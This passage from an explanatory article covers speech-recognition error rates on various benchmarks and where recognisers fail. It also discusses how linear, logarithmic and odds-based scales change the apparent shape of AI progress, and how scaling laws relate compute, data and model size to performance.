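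Neither ranking includes human transcribers. The best available link to them is *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, which compared the system with five professional services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The four purely human services were together only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper, while the fifth, whose transcribers had a computer's help, was 1.15 points more accurate. Several recognisers now make far fewer errors than Whisper, so they probably outperform routine human transcription on recordings like these. But 25 recordings are a small sample, and the services didn't make the kind of effort that IBM paid for in 2017.

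Machines now transcribe speech much more cheaply than people do. In November 2026, Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 cost $1.67 for 1,000 minutes of audio, had an error rate of 2.0% and worked about 340 times faster than people speak. Rev charged $1.25 a minute in 2022. The "fast, free, and decent" transcription that Matt Thompson forecast in 2010 has more or less arrived for clear recordings.

### How much the error rate depends on the test

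*Beyond Word Error Rate*, by Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, is a study of live dictation, separate from the English–Yoruba study with the same main title. In October and November 2026, the researchers played recordings to eleven systems at the speed of speech, as a microphone would deliver them. In one set, one person read aloud 73 messages, such as emails and notes, in a quiet room. Combined with the two rankings, their results show how much the error rate can vary within one product line, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which has one version for recorded files and another for live speech.

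| Material | Version | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known passage, 107 speakers in a studio | Live | 1.3% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |
| The same passage in a whisper | Live | 1.5% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |
| Requests to voice assistants | Files | 1.6% | Artificial Analysis |
| Speeches in the European Parliament | Files | 1.8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Earnings calls, corrected transcripts | Files | 4.1% | Artificial Analysis |
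| Short English clips | Files | 5.8% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Long English recordings | Files | 7.3% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Dictated messages, against what the speaker said | Live | 8.8% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |
| Dictated messages, against what the speaker meant to write | Live | 12.8% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |

The last two rows come from the same transcripts. The speaker sometimes repeated a word or made a correction, so an accurate transcript of the speech in those places differs from the intended message. ElevenLabs offers a setting that removes such slips, which lowered its error rate to 5.1% against the intended message and 4.5% against the spoken words. The test also counted "seven" as an error where the message had "7", a difference that the two rankings ignore. When the researchers also counted errors in capitalisation and punctuation, the eleven systems' error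 rates on these messages ranged from 9.1% to 22.8% with default settings.

### Where recognisers still fail

Background voices remain a severe problem. One part of the dictation test used audiobook sentences replayed in a room and recorded with a distant microphone while other people talked. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because systems left words out. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips and had an error rate of about 40% on the others. The study had no human listeners, so it doesn't show how far machines are behind people in such a room.

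Microsoft's 2016 speech recogniser treated each telephone line as having one speaker. On two CallHome lines where a second person joined in, its error rates for that person were 37.5% and 64.7%.

Some products transcribe whispers almost as well as normal speech, while others do much worse. In the studio recordings of 107 people, Gemini's error rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.1% when they whispered, while Zoom's rose from 0.9% to 25.0%. Some of these failures happen before the recogniser receives any sound, because many applications first run a small program that detects speech and discards everything else. When the researchers put such a detector in front of Whisper, its error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. When they made the detector used with the open model Qwen3-ASR less strict, the share of missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%.

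Dialects with few written records are difficult for every system. On 20 clips of Emirati Arabic, the eleven systems had error rates between 48.8% and 61.8% with default settings. Of the 21 non-English clips on which all eleven systems exceeded 30%, 14 were Emirati and 6 were Saudi. Some of these errors may just be spelling differences, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. Most systems had error rates below 10% on Mandarin and the European languages.

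Speech impairments raise error rates too, although training on similar voices helps. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) tested an open recogniser on 124 speakers who were not in its training data and grouped them by how accurately Whisper transcribed them. In the most severe group, further training on impaired speech cut the share of characters the recogniser got wrong from 51.9% to 30.6%, a 41% reduction, compared with 20% in the mildest group.

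Names can be hard to transcribe even in clean recordings. Together AI, a cloud-computing company, collected 2,262 recordings of 78 people in the United States saying the names of San Francisco streets, such as "Cesar Chavez" and "Alemany". Together AI reports that 15 leading models had an average error rate of 39%, while the accompanying paper, *Sorry, I Didn’t Catch That* (2026), gives 44%. Accuracy was 64% for people who spoke only English and 46% for those whose main language was not English. The paper estimates that if San Francisco's taxis relied on these models, the average pickup would be 1.26 miles off, about a five-minute drive.

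When a street name is spoken on its own, the recogniser has no neighbouring words to help identify it. It therefore tends to transcribe a rare name as a common one that sounds similar, just as "recognize speech" was chosen over "wreck a nice beach".

Such failures barely affect overall error rates. In the dictated messages, names made up 183 of 10,776 words. The product Deepgram got 81.4% of the names right, compared with 91.1% of other words, and this gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to its error rate.

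The same is true of web addresses and other strings in which every character counts. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench*, which another testing company updated in August 2026, measures how often systems recover exact values from English workplace speech. The systems recovered 98–99% of dates and plain numbers, but 62% of email addresses, 57% of postal addresses and 46% of web addresses. The most accurate system completed 68% of the tasks.

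### Why small error rates matter in dictation

Dictation is useful when it saves more typing time than corrections take. *Beyond Word Error Rate* cites a study of short messages on phones, which found that speech was about three times faster than typing but left slightly more errors in the final text.

The error rate at which dictation becomes faster than typing depends on how long each error takes to find and fix. Suppose someone types 40 words a minute and speaks 150. A 100-word message then takes 150 seconds to type and 40 seconds to dictate, so dictation saves 110 seconds before corrections. If each error takes 10 seconds to fix, dictation is faster as long as the message contains fewer than 11 errors. If each takes 30 seconds, because the user has to reread the text to find it, dictation is faster only with three or fewer errors. An improvement in the error rate from 8% to 3% would therefore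 make dictation faster than typing for a user who needs 30 seconds per error. A user who needs 10 seconds would already have been saving time at 8%, and would save more at 3%.

Many people would rather not correct anything. With word accuracy p and independent errors, a text of n words is perfect with probability

p^n

| Word accuracy | Perfect 20-word sentences | Perfect 100-word messages |
|---|---|---|
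| 80% | 1% | Almost none |
| 90% | 12% | Almost none |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

At 80% accuracy, where Fortner thought conversational speech recognition had stalled, a user would have to correct nearly every sentence. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% changes only four words in a hundred but more than doubles the share of sentences with no errors. For longer messages, most of the benefit comes above 99%, where errors in the reference transcripts make benchmarks least reliable.

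However, real errors are not independent and tend to come in groups, for example when a speaker mumbles or a lorry passes. If errors always came in pairs, a recogniser with 95% accuracy would get about 60% of sentences completely right instead of 36%, because the same number of errors would fall in fewer sentences.

Grouped errors can also be worse for the user. On quiet English messages, Zoom and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate, 7.4% and 7.3%, but on the 16 whispered messages, Zoom left out 28% of the words, mostly in a few messages, while GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 1%. Two systems from AssemblyAI each cut off the last three or more words of 4 of the 16. The user may notice a wrong word because it looks odd, but a missing ending leaves no visible gap, so the user may send the message without it.

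## Can the same progress be both linear and exponential?

A speech recogniser that goes from 95% to 97.5% accuracy gains 2.5 percentage points, halves its errors and doubles the average number of words between them. Graphs of these measures over several years can make the same history look like a slowdown, steady progress or exponential growth.

### One history on several scales

Suppose a recogniser starts with an error rate of 20% and engineers halve it in every period.

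| Period | Error rate | Accuracy | Halvings so far | Words per error | Odds of a correct word, on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0 | 5 | 241 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 1 | 10 | 382 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 2 | 20 | 512 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 3 | 40 | 636 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 4 | 80 | 759 |

Accuracy flattens because each gain is half the size of the one before. The number of times the error rate has halved, a logarithmic measure, rises in a straight line, while the number of words per error grows exponentially.

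The last column shows the odds that the recogniser gets a word right, which rise from 4:1 to 79:1, converted to the Elo scale used in chess. The conversion multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400. On this scale, progress slows slightly at first and is then almost linear.

In chess, a player who is rated d points higher than an opponent has odds of winning, leaving draws aside, of

10^(d/400) to 1

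A lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1, or 91% of games, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, or 99%. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly constant rate, so some papers describe chess as a field in which AI improves only linearly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replies that the improvement could equally be called exponential, because the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have multiplied by a similar factor each year. But their share of wins against that opponent levels off towards 100%.

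Changing the scale does not change which of two systems scored higher or when a system passed a given level. People can therefore check a forecast such as "an error rate below 5% by 2020" without agreeing on the shape of the curve.

### Was image recognition slowing down in 2017?

In 2017 a blogger compared AI progress in several fields and concluded that speech recognition was improving linearly, while image recognition was slowing down as it approached human accuracy. After hearing the objection that accuracy must flatten near 100%, the blogger plotted the logarithm of the error rate instead. On this scale, results from ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, improved in a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. The blogger withdrew the claim of a slowdown in a second post.

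Progress can slow on a logarithmic scale as well as a linear one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the lowest error rate roughly halved in the five years after 1998, to 0.4%, and then took about fifteen more years to halve again.

The blogger did not revise the claim about speech, although the first post had also described one dictation company's results as plausibly exponential.

### Extending the Switchboard record

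The best published error rate on Switchboard fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 5.1% in 2017. That is an average drop of 1.8 percentage points a year, or one halving every 3.6 years. The next table compares the records of other years with a straight line and an exponential curve through these two results.

| Year | Best published error rate | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
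| 2014 | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| 2016 | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| 2017 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 4.3% | −2.2% | 2.4% |

Six years of results were not enough to tell the curves apart. The 2014 record is closer to the straight line, and the 2016 record is closer to the exponential. After 2017, both curves fall faster than the published results. The straight line reaches zero around 2020, and the exponential gives 2.4% in 2021, when the best published figure was 4.3%.

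The same 2011 network had an error rate of 18.5% on a different test, made up of calls from 2003. Starting from that figure would mix two tests but give a similar result. The error rate would fall by 2.2 percentage points a year or halve every 3.2 years, so the straight line would reach zero in 2019 and the exponential would reach 2.2% in 2021.

The linear forecast was the bolder one here because it implied perfect transcription by about 2020, although "linear" usually sounds more cautious. Measured in words per error, the same straight line rises from 6 in 2011 to 20 in 2017 and reaches infinity around 2020. Ord discusses this kind of case, using the example of a machine whose average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. He borrows a term from physics and calls this a "coordinate singularity", an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure.

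Mistakes in the reference transcripts make the exponential harder to judge. After the rescoring, the 2021 system's error rate was 2.3%, almost exactly what the exponential predicts. But that match is a coincidence, because the 2011 and 2017 results that define the curve were not corrected for those mistakes.

A fairer comparison adjusts all three results. If correcting the transcripts would have lowered the earlier error rates by the same 1.7 points as the 2021 rate, the real rates were 14.4% in 2011, 3.4% in 2017 and 2.6% in 2021. The error rate then halved every 2.9 years until 2017, and afterwards fell at a pace that would halve it in about 10 years, or about 16 years without the adjustment. The pace would have stayed the same throughout only if errors in the reference transcripts accounted for about 4.1 points, far more than the rescoring found.

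Progress on Switchboard therefore probably slowed after 2017, though by less than the published figures suggest. This is uncertain because the adjustment for the older systems is an assumption. Recognisers also learn from transcripts made in similar ways to the reference transcripts, so they may reproduce some of the same mistakes and have them scored as correct.

### Scales that rank and scales that measure

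Some numbers only rank things. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a maths test on which one person scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4. The first person is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

Temperature in degrees Celsius carries more information because the steps are equal. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful. A scale needs equal steps to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and it also needs a true zero to show that progress is exponential or that one system is ten times better than another.

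Most benchmark scores have both properties as counts of correct answers, but not as measures of ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult maths problems. A model whose score rises by 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems required. The choice of problems also affects the shape of a benchmark's curve. If many problems are about equally difficult, scores will jump when models reach that level, even if the models improve steadily.

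Word error rate has the same limitation. A system with a 5% error rate makes half as many errors as one with 10%, but that does not make it twice as good at understanding speech. Even in chess, where winning is nearly the whole point, Lewis doubts that the odds of winning fully capture ability. The best programs would never lose to a person, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by finding superhuman moves, but more by never making a clear mistake.

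Two people can also need different scales for the same ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work at regular intervals and wants as few mistakes as possible in each interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. If a task consists of independent steps and the AI fails at each with probability ε, the longest task that it completes with probability q has

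n = log(q) / log(1 − ε)

steps, which is roughly −ln(q)/ε when ε is small. The following table applies this to both engineers.

| Chance of failure per step | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 90% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 95% | 277 steps |

The engineer who always assigns 20 steps sees diminishing improvement, while the one who wants longer tasks sees the length double each time. The steps in real tasks are not independent, but the example shows that both engineers can describe their experience accurately and still disagree about the trend.

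The choice of measure also affects predictions about competition. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a ceiling, a developer with a fixed budget eventually almost catches up with a rival whose spending grows exponentially, as long as chips and methods keep improving for both. On many measures without a ceiling, the gap never closes. For example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a more expensive machine is no better for that purpose, although it may still beat the smartphone.

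### Will AI be 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extrapolate an exponential trend to project that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The factor of 5,000 applies to a length of time.

O'Neill and colleagues used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. O'Neill and colleagues took the horizons for 80% success and divided them by GPT-4's. They then fitted an exponential to the ten models with "gpt" in their names, the newest from November 2025, and extended it to the end of 2030. On this curve, the horizon doubles about every seven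 months.

The calculation therefore predicts that models will complete tasks 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 could complete. Each minute of GPT-4's horizon would become about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Later tests could confirm or refute this forecast, but it is a forecast of capability only if a task that takes twice as long requires twice the ability.

Lewis shows why it is hard to believe that capability is proportional to METR's time horizon. The horizon for 50% success was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. He admits that the estimates are very uncertain for horizons this long, and that using the horizon for 80% success, the update would have added only about 40% as much as everything before it. Even that seems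 implausibly large for a routine new version.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes largely from people, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady improvement in a model would then produce exponentially longer horizons. In METR's data, a model's 50% horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of tasks it completes. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in the horizon, or about 12 doublings, would correspond to about 74 percentage points on the test. The explanation is only a hypothesis, and Lewis accepts that time could be the better measure of ability and that the intuition against it could be wrong.

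Researchers who look for changes in the pace of progress also have to choose a scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so steady doubling counts as steady progress, not acceleration.

The 5,000 figure is also an uncertain extrapolation. When O'Neill and colleagues fitted all 32 models in METR's data, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 6.0 to 7.8 months. Five years of growth would multiply the horizon by about 1,000 at the faster rate and about 200 at the slower one. O'Neill and colleagues also caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

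### Units with a meaning outside the test

One way to avoid arbitrary scales is to measure something people already count for other reasons. In dictation, the obvious choice is the number of errors to correct. If every correction takes equally long, halving the error rate halves the work, so the plain error rate is the right scale for someone who edits transcripts. On Switchboard, the improvement from 2011 to 2017 would save an editor 110 corrections per 1,000 words, and the improvement from 2017 to 2021 would save 8. By this measure progress clearly slowed, because few errors were left to correct. However, the measure gives all errors equal weight and covers only one kind of recording.

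Hours of human work apply to far more tasks, and employers already pay for them. But the length of a task depends on who does it. According to Lewis, outside programmers took about ten times as long as METR's own staff on tasks from the maintenance of METR's code. A long horizon also doesn't show how much time a model saves. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Experiments that time people with and without AI measure the saving directly, but only for the people, tasks and tools tested.

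The amount of data a system needs to reach a given standard also has a true zero. The researcher François Chollet, whose view Ord summarises, holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so ability should be measured relative to inputs such as training data. In speech recognition, for example, the first deep networks needed only about a sixth as much recorded speech as the older method to reach a 17.1% error rate on Switchboard. That ratio applies only to this target, and the older method might never have reached a stricter one with any amount of data. A method that learns efficiently may also perform worse than one trained on far more data.

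Lewis considers money the least bad unit for AI as a whole. What customers pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, even if nobody can say how much more capable the model is. But prices also depend on competition, subsidies and how quickly businesses learn to use a product, and small differences in ability can produce huge differences in income. For example, the best footballers earn many times as much as ordinary professionals, but they don't run many times as fast. The answer can also depend on which economic measure is used. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect of AI on employment is still hard to detect.

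## Why does exponential growth in computing buy slower growth in performance?

On most measures, performance has grown more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess programs, for example, have needed about ten times as much computing to quadruple their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In some fields, each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same amount to a score, so exponential growth in computing produces linear progress. In others, it removes roughly the same share of the errors, so progress is exponential but much slower than the growth in computing.

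### Computing power in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line.

| Field | Measure of computing | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
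|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Operations per second | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Capacity of the US weather agency's computers | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Total operations | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Capacity of BP's computers | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

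The computing power used by the chess programs grew by 38% a year from 1957 to 2019, or tenfold about every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth should have added 34 points a year, and the actual average gain was 37.6. In weather prediction, the error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew roughly a hundred-million-fold.

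Returns diminish so strongly because of how these programs work. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. Each extra turn takes ten times as much computation. A weather program divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computation.

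The evidence is much better for chess and weather than for the other fields. The protein folding result uses only five data points, because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information about computing. The oil result comes from one company, because Thompson and colleagues lacked reliable data for three others. It also depends on a correction of 14 percentage points a year, because oil gets harder to find once companies have drilled the easy sites.

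Programmers improved their methods while machines got faster, and a straight-line fit cannot separate their effects, so the "variation explained" by computing power wasn't necessarily caused by hardware alone. In chess, the fit leaves only 12% of the variation for everything except computing power. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him, examined 200 million positions per second. Better programming must therefore have contributed far more than the 12% suggests. The main evidence that computing power also matters by itself comes from experiments. The weather agency, for example, gives a program twice as long to run and checks whether the forecast improves.

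The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents from 0.02 to 0.11, which described most of the data about as well as the straight lines. The shape also depends on the scale, since the same record of chess progress is exponential when measured by the programs' odds of winning.

### Roger Moore's calculation for speech

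Roger Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, asked how many hours of recordings a recogniser would need to match a person. He used results from a team led by Lori Lamel, who had trained a classical recogniser of broadcast news on different amounts of speech. The error rate was 26.4% with 8 hours and 21.0% with 140 hours. Plotted against the logarithm of the hours, the results fell close to a straight line, with a slope of

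(26.4 − 21.0) / log₁₀(140/8) = 5.4 / 1.24 ≈ 4.3 points per tenfold increase

Removing the remaining 21 points would take about 4.8 more tenfold increases, which means roughly 10 million hours.

Moore compared this with how much speech people hear. He estimated that a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an 80-year-old 150,000, based on studies of families and a rough guess about adults' conversations and television. Ten million hours is therefore nearly 70 lifetimes of speech. In an earlier version, *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), he calculated that a recogniser trained on as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard would still have an error rate of 12%.

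The figure of 10 million hours depends heavily on the choice of data and curve. A later set of results from the same team gave only 600,000 to 800,000 hours. A straight line must eventually reach zero, whereas a power law never does. The next table extends both curves, each drawn through the results for 8 and 140 hours. The three measured results in between lie within half a point of both curves.

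| Hours of training speech | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 140 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 15% |
| 1 million | 4% | 10% |
| 10 million | 0% | 9% |

Under the power law, the error rate would still be 9% even with 10 million hours of data, so Moore's method may have been too optimistic about the benefit of more data for classical recognisers.

Moore concluded that more data would not be enough and that researchers needed an approach that changed the slope. He was right. The first deep networks needed less than a sixth as much speech as the old method to reach the same error rate on Switchboard. By 2016, a recogniser trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone calls matched professionals doing routine transcription of such calls. Moore had expected machines to need 100 to 1,000 times as much speech as a person, but by his estimates 2,000 hours is only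 slightly more than a three-year-old has heard.

However, that recogniser had trained on the same kind of calls it was tested on, and also had a language model trained on a lot of text. A ten-year-old can follow many kinds of speech, and recognisers that aim for similar breadth use enormous amounts of audio. Whisper used 680,000 hours in 2022, about 68 times as much as a ten-year-old has heard, and *OLMoASR* (2025) describes a collection of up to a million hours. These totals cover more voices and recording conditions than any child meets, and Whisper's covers many languages, so the comparison with one person is loose.

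Increasing the hours of speech alone still reduces errors only slightly. *OLMoASR* trained a small network, with 74 million weights, on amounts of speech ranging from 50,000 to a million hours, and kept the total amount of training constant. Twenty times as much speech lowered the error rate by 2.1 percentage points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. The paper suggests that the network may have been too small or needed longer training.

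### Scaling laws and their exponents

Researchers describe such diminishing returns with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its inputs. The basic form, as given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is either training compute, the amount of data or the size of the model. L is the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next. L∞ is the loss that remains however large C gets, because nobody can predict every word. A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as C grows.

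Suppose α is 0.05 and the floor is zero. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. To halve the loss, developers need 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Exponents differ greatly between tasks. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured them by training networks on increasing amounts of data and choosing the best network size for each amount. The exponent was 0.30 for the share of letters that a speech recogniser got wrong, but only 0.066 for the loss of a language model that predicted words. Theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured values were smaller.

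*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a newer study of speech, varied network size from 250 million to 18 billion weights. With 36 times as many weights, the average error rate on six English tests fell from 12.1% to 6.3%, which implies an exponent of about 0.18. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so compute grew roughly in proportion to their size.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives about 0.05 as a typical published exponent for language model loss as a function of compute.

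| Task | Input | Exponent | Cut in error per tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Compute | 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times |
| Predicting words | Text | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Translation | Text | 0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
| Recognising English speech | Network size | 0.18 | 34% | 47 times |
| Recognising spoken letters | Recordings | 0.30 | 50% | 10 times |
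| Labelling photographs | Images | 0.31 | 51% | 9 times |

These exponents are for different inputs, so they are not directly comparable. The best network size also grows with the amount of data, so compute rises faster than data. For the word-predicting models, Hestness and colleagues found that size grew roughly as the amount of text to the power 0.7. Compute is proportional to text multiplied by size, so it grew roughly as text to the power 1.7, and an exponent of 0.066 for text corresponds to about 0.04 for compute.

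A single exponent can also hide a slowdown. For one set of models, *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports an exponent of 0.044 if the formula has no floor and 0.065 if it has one. A formula with two exponents, 0.115 for small models and 0.032 for large ones, fit the results better. At 0.032, halving the loss would take about 2.5 billion times the compute. In the speech results, the exponent similarly fell from about 0.26 between 250 million and 2 billion weights to 0.08 between 2 billion and 9 billion. Errors in the reference transcripts probably contributed to this drop.

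Moore's straight line and a power law can look alike over a short range, but a longer series can distinguish them. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) reports that a recogniser of Kinyarwanda, a language spoken in Rwanda, had an error rate of 12.51% with 50 hours of training speech, 9.82% with 200 and 7.65% with 1,000. The gain per tenfold increase in data shrank from 4.5 percentage points over the first interval to 3.1 over the second, but the exponent stayed nearly constant, at 0.17 and 0.16, as a power law would predict.

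The loss does not fall exponentially as data increase, either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports language experiments in which power laws fitted the effect of more data with 50 to 100 times less squared error than exponential curves.

But compute has grown exponentially over time, so a loss that follows a power law in compute falls exponentially over time too. With an exponent of 0.05, the loss above the floor halves for every 20 doublings of compute. Training compute of leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, so at that rate the loss above the floor would halve in about 8.7 years. With an exponent of 0.30, the error would halve in about a year and a half. Progress is exponential in both cases, but in the first it is so slow that the curve looks almost straight over a few years.

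### Better methods as a second input

Developers can also reduce errors by improving their methods, and when the exponent is small, even modest improvements save a lot of compute. Suppose a new method lowers the loss by 5% at every level of compute. To get the same gain without it, developers would need 2.8 times the compute if the exponent were 0.05, but only 1.2 times if it were 0.30. A large estimate of the compute saved by better methods can therefore reflect how little adding compute lowers the loss, as well as how good the methods are.

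Some improvements come from using the same compute differently. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) describes how Chinchilla, a study of language models, corrected an earlier one. The Chinchilla study found that developers could get a lower loss from the same compute by training smaller models on much more text.

Estimates of the contribution from better methods vary widely. In the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, factors other than computing power account for between 6% of the variation (three-day weather forecasts) and 51% (Go). In the Switchboard experiments of 2020 and 2021, which allow a more direct comparison, a year of better methods helped more than a fivefold increase in network size, and the training technique SpecAugment alone helped nearly as much as a tenfold increase. These examples come from successful projects on one test,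 so they probably overstate the usual rate.

Moore had asked for a method that changes the slope, which is harder than shifting the whole curve down. Hestness and colleagues found no method that did so within a task. Two quite different language model designs had nearly identical exponents, as did two speech recogniser designs. Changing the procedure that adjusts the weights lowered one language model's loss by about 5% but left the slope almost unchanged.

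A more recent paper, *GSLM2* (2026), reports an exception among models that learn language directly from speech. A new way of converting sound into units raised the exponent from 0.040 to 0.055, so halving the errors would take about 300,000 times as much speech instead of about 34 million times as much. Another change, which let the model process several streams of information at once, mostly shifted the curve down. The fits use only five amounts of training speech, so the difference in slope is less certain than it looks.

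The switch from classical recognisers to deep networks may also have changed the slope. Lamel's results imply an exponent of about 0.08, compared with 0.30 for the 2017 networks. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on words and the other on letters, and the recordings differ.

### Researchers and the five-to-one gap

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked at AI research as a whole. They found that the stock of computing power in the United States doubled about every two years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten. They explain this five-to-one gap with a standard formula from economics:

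Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K computing power, L the number of researchers and A their general productivity. If K doubles and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. Five doublings of K, which take ten years, double the output.

The exponent of 0.2 comes from pay in US research companies, not from data on AI. Pay makes up about 80% of the value these companies add. Under the usual assumptions about competitive markets, this means that a 1% increase in staff raises output by 0.8%. Douglas and Verstyuk assign the other 20% to computing power. The idea is that chips produce no research without people to use them, so output lags if computing grows much faster than the number of researchers.

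The formula fits the number of papers and patents fairly well over several decades, even though only the height of its curve can be adjusted. But the five-to-one ratio doesn't account for growth in the number of researchers. If their number grew by 3% a year, output would grow about 2.4 percentage points faster each year and double in seven or eight years instead of ten.

Performance also grew faster than the formula predicts. The benchmark measures, including a new index that combines results from thousands of tests, doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk think one reason is that a growing share of computing went to AI, whereas their formula holds that share constant. Nvidia's revenue, a rough proxy for spending on AI computing, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

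The choice of scale also explains part of the difference. Douglas and Verstyuk count steady gains in Elo rating as exponential progress, while Thompson and colleagues call the same kind of gains linear. Both groups found that output grew more slowly than computing power.

Douglas and Verstyuk find it noteworthy that their 0.2 is close to the exponents in machine-learning scaling laws, which they put at 0.05 to 0.15. This is weak support for the formula, because the 0.2 describes how a company divides its income, while the scaling exponents describe how a model learns. They acknowledge that the two need not match.

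### Can a small fall in loss bring a large gain in ability?

One could object that people use language models for the tasks they can do, not for their loss. A slightly lower loss might let a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail.

The definition of loss gives the objection some force. If a model's loss is L per word, its probability of producing a given passage of n words is, on average,

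e^(−n × L)

Reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 is only a 5% improvement, but it makes a typical 100-word passage e^10, or about 22,000, times more probable. This ratio does not measure usefulness, because the probability of any exact passage remains tiny and a useful answer can take many forms.

Chen and colleagues provide a better test because they gave the same speech models several kinds of task. In one, the models received a list of rare words, such as names, that might occur in a recording, though only some of them did. The table shows word error rates on clearly read audiobooks.

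| Weights | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 4.05% | 97.73% |
| 500 million | 2.65% | 2.40% |
| 1 billion | 2.30% | 2.04% |
| 2 billion | 2.18% | 1.98% |
| 4 billion | 2.03% | 2.02% |
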